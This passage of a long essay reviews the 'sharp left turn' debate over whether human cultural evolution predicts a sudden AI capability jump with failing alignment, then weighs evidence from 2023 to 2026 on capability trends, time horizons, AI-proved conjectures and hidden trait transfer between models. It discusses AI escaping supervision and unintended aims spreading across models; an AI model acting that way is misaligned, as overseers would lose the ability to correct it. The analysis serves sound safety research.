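*q* is the probability that culture alone would have produced the jump in human capability. Someone who starts out undecided should become fairly confident that the jump had general causes if *q* is near 0, and should stay undecided if *q* is 1. Pope thinks that Soares's argument needs *q* to be near 0, and that the true value is near 1.

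The value of *q* depends partly on the starting point. Once a species copies well enough for knowledge to keep accumulating, a rise far faster than genetic evolution is nearly inevitable, so *q* is close to 1. For an ordinary ape with a lot of unused learning ability, *q* seems much lower, since several species have been in that position and only one had such a rise. But a low value for culture alone would not show that Soares is right. The missing ingredient could have been a third adult to copy from or more tolerance between neighbours, and neither is a general feature of learning processes. Counting such causes along with culture would raise *q* again. It would stay low only if the missing ingredient was something like better reasoning, which an AI might also acquire suddenly.

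Mowshowitz objected to Pope's conclusion in his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He asks readers to imagine that civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, through steady gains, and that people consciously tried to spread their genes. He argues that nobody would ignore such a history when thinking about AI, so the opposite observation must count too. His argument holds in the model whenever *q* is below 1. With an even prior and *q* at 0.6, a slow rise had a 20 per cent chance and would have ruled out general causes of the kind in the model. Because a slow rise would have lowered their probability to zero, the fast rise, which had an 80 per cent chance, must raise it.

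Pope answered that the slow world is close to impossible and would break nearly all his models of how learning processes gain capabilities. That amounts to setting *q* at 1, in which case the fast rise provides no information. Mowshowitz agreed that if the human path was sufficiently overdetermined, there is no reason to cite it, and that people should discuss the underlying mechanisms instead. Their disagreement is therefore about how likely the human rise was.

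### Where Mowshowitz and Pope talk past each other

Pope listed three things a developer would have to do to repeat the human jump for the same reasons: deliberately create an inner learner whose training objective doesn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the process that built it, and let it run without supervision. Mowshowitz replied that an accidental inner learner would be as dangerous as a deliberate one, that it would only need to be better in the ways that matter, and that supervision could exist and still fail. Pope answered that he had been describing only a repeat of the human case. Mowshowitz's points are good reasons to worry about AI, but they don't make human evolution better evidence for that worry.

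A cause can operate in both human evolution and AI training without giving reason to expect the same outcome. Pope's example is that, in both, a stronger optimiser that runs for longer makes more progress. By this rule, AI performance should keep improving along its existing trend as developers add computing power. The same rule predicts an enormous leap in human evolution, because culture suddenly preserved learning that used to disappear.

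They also use "sharp left turn" differently. Pope means a sudden gain in generality together with the failure of earlier alignment. Mowshowitz applies the term more loosely, and says that people make small sharp left turns all the time, whenever new powers or knowledge lead them to behave differently. By his usage, a fast enough takeoff of any kind would qualify, including two that Pope himself considers possible:

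- AI systems contribute to AI research, and progress speeds up sharply once their contributions exceed those of humans.
- AI systems seek out new training data for themselves, for example by running and analysing biological experiments much faster than scientists can.

Pope expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human rise, because neither would suddenly release a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects them to give people time for experiments and to produce narrower gains, since a model would still need data from each new field. Mowshowitz asks why human-level AI researchers, running fast and in many copies, would not speed up progress by orders of magnitude. He pictures a takeoff lasting a few years at most, compared with decades for the information age, centuries for the industrial age and millennia for the agricultural age. His forecast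 rests on what these AI systems could do, and would be equally well supported if nobody knew anything about human evolution.

Pope also argued that alignment would mostly survive the first route. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, which make 88 pairs, and expected no catastrophic interference in any of them. His main exception was for methods that depend on the details of a network's internal structure. Mowshowitz took this as a general claim that alignment is easy, but Pope said he was claiming only that AI research by AI systems would not in itself cause misalignment. His claim about the 88 pairs is a forecast rather than a result, and he proposed testing it by choosing pairs at random and checking whether the advance made the alignment technique less effective.

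### Improvements that researchers might overlook

Christiano expects smoother progress in AI because developers select for usefulness throughout, whereas evolution did not select for technology. Richard Ngo answers in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that developers can also miss something simple and powerful for a long time. For instance, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, the field dismissed neural networks, which later became the basis of modern AI. Ngo suspects that researchers who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees.

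Ngo gave only a 30 per cent probability that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI, and 50 per cent that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. A commenter concluded that Christiano's argument had about an 85 per cent chance of being wrong, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. This assumes that both claims must be true for Christiano to be right. Rohin Shah thought the claim about animals counted against Christiano's argument, because a jump is more plausible when a simple change can produce it. Ngo changed his mind only slightly about takeoff, because he was weighing a reply to a reply to an argument and trusted the conclusion less at each step.

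The effect of an overlooked idea depends on how it combines with computing power. Suppose one idea adds 100 units of performance and another triples whatever the hardware delivers. If researchers find them when hardware delivers 100 units, the results are 200 and 300. If they find them when it delivers 10,000, the results are 10,100 and 30,000. By then the first idea hardly matters, while the second causes a much bigger jump than it would have earlier. Ngo thinks AI research has probably moved towards ideas that multiply performance.

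Shah's main reply is that progress depends more on what developers optimize for than on how clever they are, so even developers with no more foresight than natural selection would make fairly steady progress in usefulness if they kept measuring it. Ngo doubts that developers can always measure what they want. They may train a model on tasks that are easy to score and hope that broader skills follow, as happened with the language model GPT-3. Those skills could then arrive as unpredictably as human ones did. He concedes that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, which would make its usefulness grow more smoothly, and that the research group AI Impacts found sudden jumps to be rare in other technologies.

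Ngo's point still holds despite Pope's conditional, because the history of AI includes its own example of a neglected idea. It shows how a jump could happen, but gives little reason to expect one as large as the human rise.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he argues that Pope's account of culture leaves out much of what makes knowledge grow. For progress, people need to generate and pass on ideas, select the ones that work, and keep building on those without any fixed limit. Byrnes says Pope deals only with generating and passing on ideas, and in this respect language models are already more like humans than like other animals. An AI that did only this could keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it,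 especially with a person checking its work. An AI that did all three could go as far beyond present knowledge as modern science has gone beyond ancient Egypt.

The criticism is fairer about selection than about accumulation. Pope's whole explanation depends on knowledge outliving the people who acquired it, but in his calculation he assumes that a fixed share of learning survives, without considering whether it is the right share. Kulveit's account of practices that compete and spread was partly an attempt to fill this gap.

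Selection can come from outside, when an experiment fails or a company goes bankrupt. It can also come from what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, coherent and consistent with what one already knows. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. The chess program AlphaZero also improved without new data, but the rules of chess determined who had won each game. AI systems that prove theorems can use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. Human mathematicians built the subject without one, and their discernment improved as they worked.

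In his exchange with Mowshowitz, Pope described selection as a repeated cycle in which a model produces many answers, a person, program or another model scores them, and the first model trains on the best. This works as long as the scores reflect real quality, which they do for a very long time in chess or formal proof. In most other fields, Pope expects the scores to become less accurate and progress to stop until somebody gathers new data.

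Byrnes argues that learning requires new data, but that discernment drives and directs it. Researchers need discernment to decide which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean, and some have learned far more than others from the same amount of measurement. In a comment on Pope's essay, Byrnes compared two ways to spend a week learning about AI. In one, a random number generator picks the papers and the reader must spend exactly one second on each word. In the other, the reader can follow promising leads, stop to think and return to confusing passages. Almost anyone would learn more the second way, even though the same papers are available in both cases.

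The comparison shows that better judgement gets more from existing information, but it doesn't show how much judgement can achieve without new information. Byrnes imagines a cynic who says that moral philosophy, economics and military strategy, where outside tests are scarce, have made no real progress in fifty years. He calls this much too strong but sees some truth in it. Mathematics also suits his argument best, because a careful reader can often find a mistake without an outside test.

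### What a model learns and then loses

In his 2025 review, Byrnes thought that no publicly available model had all three ingredients to any significant degree. A person can permanently drop a belief they realise is wrong, and a scientific community can correct its textbooks. A language model could correct itself within a conversation, but doing so did not change its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

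A model may work out how a company's software fits together during a long session and lose all of it when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) compares such models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who remember their past but cannot form new memories. This is a difficulty for Pope's claim that AI has no large store of wasted learning. He compared the computing power of successive training runs, which leaves out what models learn during sessions. If developers found a way to move that learning into the weights, they would remove an obstacle much like the one he thinks culture removed for humans. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), Sholto Douglas of the AI company Anthropic predicts a satisfying solution by the end of 2026.

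AI systems already keep some of what they learn, which limits the possible gain from keeping all of it. Models write notes for later sessions, search stored documents and summarise their own work, and developers can use records of past sessions in training. If these methods preserve 1 per cent of the useful learning, perfect retention would multiply the amount preserved by 100; if they preserve 10 per cent, by 10. Nobody has measured the share, but any substantial retention leaves less room for a jump than in Pope's account of other animals, which pass on almost nothing they learn.

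Byrnes doubts that notes can replace learning that changes the model itself. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines a model whose training data contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. It receives several textbooks on the subject and a scratchpad. A student could master the books in a few months because her brain would change as she read. The model must make sense of everything afresh each time it produces a word, and Byrnes predicts that it would never learn enough to extend the subject. Notes from an earlier attempt would have the same limitation as the textbooks, because the model would have to make sense of them afresh too.

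One critic replies that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own way of reading, so that each note made the next idea easier. The critic adds that automating AI research may not require a model to absorb anything as new as linear algebra would be to that student. Byrnes noted that nobody had run his experiment. The missing ability could arrive abruptly if Byrnes is right that it is a new way of learning, or improve gradually if the critic is right that models can develop it by getting better at using their notes.

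### The designer who went away

Byrnes replaces evolution in the comparison with an imaginary designer called Ev, a demigod who makes humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants each of them to behave in ways that spread their genes. She gives them brains that learn throughout life, along with built-in drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests the design in Africa, where it works well, and then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, contraceptives and drugs that suppress the appetite she designed.

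Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI, human learning for the AI's training, and Ev's absence for a period in which AI systems work things out and act without detailed human supervision. The story avoids Pope's main objection because it contains no slow outer process that creates and discards billions of learners. A learner with a fixed design keeps learning, changes its own surroundings, and ends up with options that its designer never considered. Byrnes thinks this would continue, and that Ev would be even more surprised if she came back after another 100,000 years.

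Ev's story is better evidence that change can surprise an observer than that it happens suddenly. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so for 88 per cent of her absence she would have found only hunters and gatherers. If she had visited every thousand years, she would have seen much smaller changes between most of her 100 visits, and could have stepped in at each one. Byrnes accepts that people can watch an AI far more closely than Ev watched humans, and that this difference is important. He also expects the transition to AI with all three ingredients to be more gradual than a single training run, taking perhaps a couple of years, but he fears that people will waste the time.

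*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) tries to unite these positions through "optimization slack", which is how far a learning process can go before the process overseeing it corrects it. Evolution left brains a lot of slack, since its only feedback on a lifetime of learning was whether the animal reproduced. Ev's long absence is another example of slack. The idea suggests useful measurements, such as how many steps an AI takes between rounds of feedback, or whether a model that gets frequent feedback behaves better in new situations than one that gets little.

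However, the term covers two different gaps. In Pope's account, the important gap was the loss of knowledge between generations, which culture narrowed. In the story of Ev, the gap is a lack of supervision, which culture widened by taking people further from anything she had tested. A commenter adds that the amount of slack in AI training would not settle the dispute. Finding plenty might lead Pope's side to concede, but finding little would not reassure Soares's side, because people might still be unable or unwilling to make the right corrections.

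### Why both sides appeal to culture

In 2019 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that the cultural account is reassuring because it makes a sudden jump in AI's abilities less likely. If humans succeeded through their ability to innovate, a small change in the brain may have made the difference, and a similar change could suddenly transform AI. The cultural account instead attributes human success to the ability to absorb what others have learned, which the language model GPT-2 could already do to some extent and only had to get better at. Others have since added that language models never faced the start-up problem that held chimpanzees back, because a vast written culture already existed for them to learn from.

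A critic of Barnett's argument replied that GPT-2 picked up only superficial knowledge. A better learning method might let a model understand what it read far more deeply, and the model could learn from everything people had ever written. In this version, "culture overhang" means the stock of human knowledge, which makes a jump larger because an AI would not need the centuries that people spent building it. Both sides can therefore accept that humans owe their success to culture. They disagree about how much of the available knowledge AI systems have already absorbed, which cannot be determined from human history.

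AI systems might also build up a culture of their own. Cannell expects the start of culture to be a one-time event that AI will not repeat, but human culture has always depended on people, who learn slowly. If one person has a skill that takes five years to learn, and everyone who has it trains one other person at a time, about 1,000 people will have it after 50 years. Developers can copy a trained AI 1,000 times almost at once. If a discovery by one copy could reach all the others within a day, knowledge would be passed on about 7,300 times in a 20-year human generation.

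Speed and numbers alone would not be enough. In Henrich's model, a larger population helps only because learners' attempts vary. A million copies of one AI model that all made the same attempt would add no more than a single learner. The copies would need to try different things and recognise which had worked, and many failures would still take time to show up in the world.

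## What AI systems have shown since 2023

Pope published his essay in April 2023, four weeks after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, so most of the evidence about his forecast has appeared since then. He and Christiano expected AI to improve without enormous jumps. Soares gave no date for the sharp left turn, so steady progress so far doesn't refute him, but a sudden gain across many fields at once would support him. The role of culture in human history suggests also testing whether an AI trained on human writing can go beyond it, and whether the AI retains what it learns while in use.

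### How smoothly capability rose

The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into a Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 at its release, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a record on release. The record rose by about 6 points a year before September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models have since raised it by about 14 points a year. All 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 scored within 2.2 points of their line, a gap equal to about two months' progress.

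The line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the older one, a gap equal to about nine months' progress at the old rate. This jump is noticeable but far smaller than the one Soares describes, in which an AI masters several sciences at once.

AI progress may have accelerated gradually rather than at a single point. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but several smoothly accelerating curves fitted the data nearly as well as two straight lines. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the change came in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed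 no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Some observers had expected more abrupt progress as developers greatly increased reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores on its attempts. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. The record up to mid-2026 therefore favours Christiano's and Pope's views.

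Progress was less steady in the following months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release in November, beating the previous record of 169. The trend line had predicted about 168, which put the model roughly five months ahead. The record had risen 11.5 points in five months, twice the usual rate. Calculating the rate up to a new record tends to exaggerate it, and Bogaart and her colleagues call the score just one data point.

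AI systems may be speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Globaia points out that the estimate is subjective and covers one company, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Pope had allowed for this kind of takeoff, so a doubling of speed does not distinguish his position from Soares's.

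In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a simpler explanation for a recent jump at OpenAI in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026, which let it apply two years of research and a good deal of unused computing power almost at once. gw offers this as the default explanation, without claiming to know that it is right. If it is, AI development had an overhang of its own, which weakens Pope's claim that it has no large store of wasted effort. But it would also illustrate his idea that removing one obstacle can produce a jump without any new kind of intelligence.

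### How the measure affects apparent jumps

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules and goals the player has to discover. It comes close to testing general intelligence. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

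A steady improvement could have produced those two scores. Epoch AI combines mathematics tests with a formula in which the chance of solving a problem depends on the model's ability *θ* and the problem's difficulty *b*:

chance = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The number *a* is larger for problems that separate weak and strong models more sharply. If ability rises by the same amount each month, the odds of success grow by the same factor each month. Treating the ARC score as a chance of success that started at 1 per cent, the odds would have had to roughly double every month:

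| March | April | May | June | July | August | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 16% | 29% | 46% | 64% | 79% |

If the odds of success doubled every month, the score would rise by one percentage point in the first month and by 18 between September and October, even though ability grew at a constant rate. The low score in March therefore does not show that models lacked this ability then. Doubling the odds every month is still fast, and a defender of the threshold view can fairly say that this ability is the one that was supposed to matter.

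A model's score also depends on the setup used to test it. According to ARC Prize, the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

A jump in one skill may also disappear in a general average. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, while its gain in finding them was unclear. Fable 5, a model of the same class released two months later, scored only half a point above the trend on the general index, though its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, which may have lowered its score a little. The jump in hacking was still important, since one dangerous skill can be enough to do harm. Tests can also hide the size of a jump, because even a much stronger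 system cannot score above the maximum. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5 per cent for an earlier model.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. This growth looks like a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise on an ordinary graph, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, where every doubling takes up the same space. Equal multiples may not be equally hard, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI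 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving model would therefore seem to improve faster in the easier range.

Recent horizons are also very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. But that estimate had a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks in the test. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

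The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times and found that some errors could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling times by less than 10 per cent. An error that inflates every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged.

These results don't show that models can do a day of ordinary office work. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most human work that lasts months requires collaboration. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the Capabilities Index with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long.

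### Whether AI stops at the limits of human knowledge

In one version of the argument, "culture overhang" means the stock of human knowledge. Culture has evolved to be easy for people to learn, pass on and recombine, so an AI that learns in a similar way should pick it up quickly, make a few discoveries just beyond what humans know, and then advance more slowly. Barnett's critic instead expected the same stock of knowledge to make a jump larger.

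Most tests cannot distinguish these predictions, because people wrote the questions and already know the answers. Unsolved problems are more informative. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes wrote that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, but hinted that this might already be out of date. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In six months during a wave of AI results, mathematicians and AI systems settled 32 of the top 100, more than were settled from 1992 to 2025.

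These problems are among those mathematicians write about most, so the solutions were hardly minor discoveries that people had overlooked. Progress could still slow. If the remaining 68 problems are as likely to be solved as the original 100 were, AI should solve about 22 of them in the next six months. A much smaller number would suggest that AI had solved the easier ones first.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known problems. A unique game is a puzzle in which the solver gives each of many variables one of *k* labels. Each rule links two variables and, for every label on one, allows exactly one label on the other. If the rules connect all the variables and some assignment obeys every rule, the solver can easily find such an assignment by trying each of the *k* labels on one variable and following the rules to label the rest.

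In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes much harder once a few rules have to fail. He proposed that for any small numbers *ε* and *δ*, there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where some assignment obeys at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of the rules from puzzles where no assignment obeys more than a fraction *δ*. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems that most experts think no fast method can solve. With both numbers at 0.01, it would be NP-hard to tell puzzles where some assignment obeys at least 99 per cent of the rules from puzzles where none obeys more than 1 per cent.

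The conjecture is important because it would set limits for many other problems. One is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible result. Researchers had shown that guaranteeing more than about 94 per cent is NP-hard, but nobody knew whether a fast method could do better than 87.8. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing more than 87.8 per cent is NP-hard.

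The AI inherited a great deal, including the question itself and a partial result that Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved in 2018. But Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains an entirely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). OpenAI also published a version of the proof for Lean, a proof assistant. The AI therefore added to an inherited body of knowledge, as human mathematicians do, and the claim that AI cannot go beyond what humans already know no longer holds, at least in mathematics.

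This result is harder to reconcile with the view that Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans set out in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They argue that large models are better thought of as a way to use information that others have accumulated, like writing, printing and markets, than as intelligent agents. Gopnik and two colleagues tested a related idea in 2023 by asking children and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. Children often chose a round-bottomed teapot. Most language models of the time did worse and tended to choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses.

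The description still fits much of what models do, such as summarising a literature or explaining a tax form. It fits less well once a model has also learned by trying many solutions and keeping those that pass a test, because some of what it learned then came from no human author. As a defender of the description can point out, people chose the conjecture, built the proof assistant and decided that the result mattered. But the model found the construction, which a printing press could not have done.

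### Where nobody can check the answer automatically

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and less well-defined tasks than before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting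 short research articles. Epoch AI concluded that the models could not yet automate that work.

The samples are small, and the staff who judged the tests had their own ideas of what makes a test useful. Still, the gap fits Pope's expectation that an AI can train on its own output only while the scores track real quality. It also fits Byrnes's argument that progress without outside tests depends on good judgement. The gap is harder to explain if one general faculty lies behind every skill, because crossing a threshold in that faculty should have improved judgement along with mathematics. A supporter of the threshold view could answer that AI has not crossed the threshold yet, which is consistent with the evidence but makes the view difficult to test.

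The slowdown that the overhang argument predicts may therefore be real outside mathematics and programming. Where answers can't be checked automatically, a model learns mainly from people's writing and their ratings of its answers, and both may keep it near the level of those people.

### Learning from earlier models

Training a new model on an older one's output is now a standard method. The new model learns methods it would otherwise have to find alone, much as people do when they inherit knowledge. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also trained a smaller model in two ways. The smaller model solved 47 per cent of the problems in a difficult school mathematics contest after trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and 73 per cent when it was trained instead on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1.

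Errors can build up in the same way. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each mainly on the previous one's output, and found that rare kinds of content disappeared first and quality then declined. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that the decline depends on throwing away older data. In a simple statistical model, let *E* be the error of the first generation. If every generation replaces the data, the error after *n* generations is *nE*. If each adds its output to everything that came before, the new noise in generation *i* affects only a fraction 1/*i* of the data, and the error is:

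*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

After 100 generations the error is 100*E* in the first case and 1.63*E* in the second, where it never exceeds 1.65*E*. As in Lewis and Laland's simulations, the rate of loss largely determines whether a tradition survives. Keeping old data prevents decline, but improvement requires someone or something to select the better outputs.

AI systems can also inherit traits that people cannot see in the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists named owls as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or very similar base models. Human culture has no obvious equivalent, and Soares's side could take this as a warning that unintended aims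 may pass between generations of models along with skills.

### Keeping what a model learns in use

Notes are an unreliable way for a model to retain what it learns during use. *The marionette theater of AI* describes agents on social media that sometimes fail to write things down.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of learning from experience in July. Models play a complex board game repeatedly, and the results suggest that they struggle to improve by playing. Mantell and Stewart report that, within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. The games differ, and the improvement in *Slay the Spire* came from newer models that developers had trained further, rather than from models learning through their own play.

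Until mid-2026, then, knowledge accumulated mainly when developers trained new models, and much less when models were in use. This counts against Pope's claim that AI has no large store of wasted learning, although models can preserve some of what they learn in notes. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published a way to measure how much they preserve. A model practises each of ten tasks with a simulated robot five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and is then tested on ten new scenes. If researchers also tested the same model without its notes, the difference would show how much it had gained from practice. Repeating the cycle many times would show whether the gains continue or level off.

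### Generations and teams of agents

Researchers have also tried to produce cumulative culture among AI agents. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained successive generations of simple agents to remember sequences, find goals in the right order and plan short routes. Each agent could watch one from the previous generation and could also explore. Agents that balanced watching and exploring did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. The advantage appeared both when agents passed on knowledge within a task and when each new network learned its skills from scratch. So accumulation does not require human brains or language, as we would expect from Pope's account. However, the researchers built the chance to learn from others into the training, and other apes seem to have found that step very difficult.

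Language-model agents show that the individual learner still matters. In December 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of these agents play a game in which one player gives up some resources and another receives twice that amount. The more successful half of each group survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, generosity increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not among those running on GPT-4o. The rules of inheritance were the same for both, so the difference came from the models. A threshold in individual ability would produce this pattern, but a difference in the models' initial generosity could also explain it.

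By autumn 2026, teams of agents were working on a much larger scale. In October, the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had taken 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to some 15,000 pages. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

The proof assistant almost completely solves the problem of transmission fidelity. If each page had a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that 15,000 pages contained none would be about 1 in 3 million. When a computer has checked every step, any agent can build on another's result without rechecking it. Axiom's project shows that AI agents can accumulate knowledge very quickly under these conditions, but measuring how much of the speed came from working as a group would require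 a comparison with a single agent that had the same total computing power.
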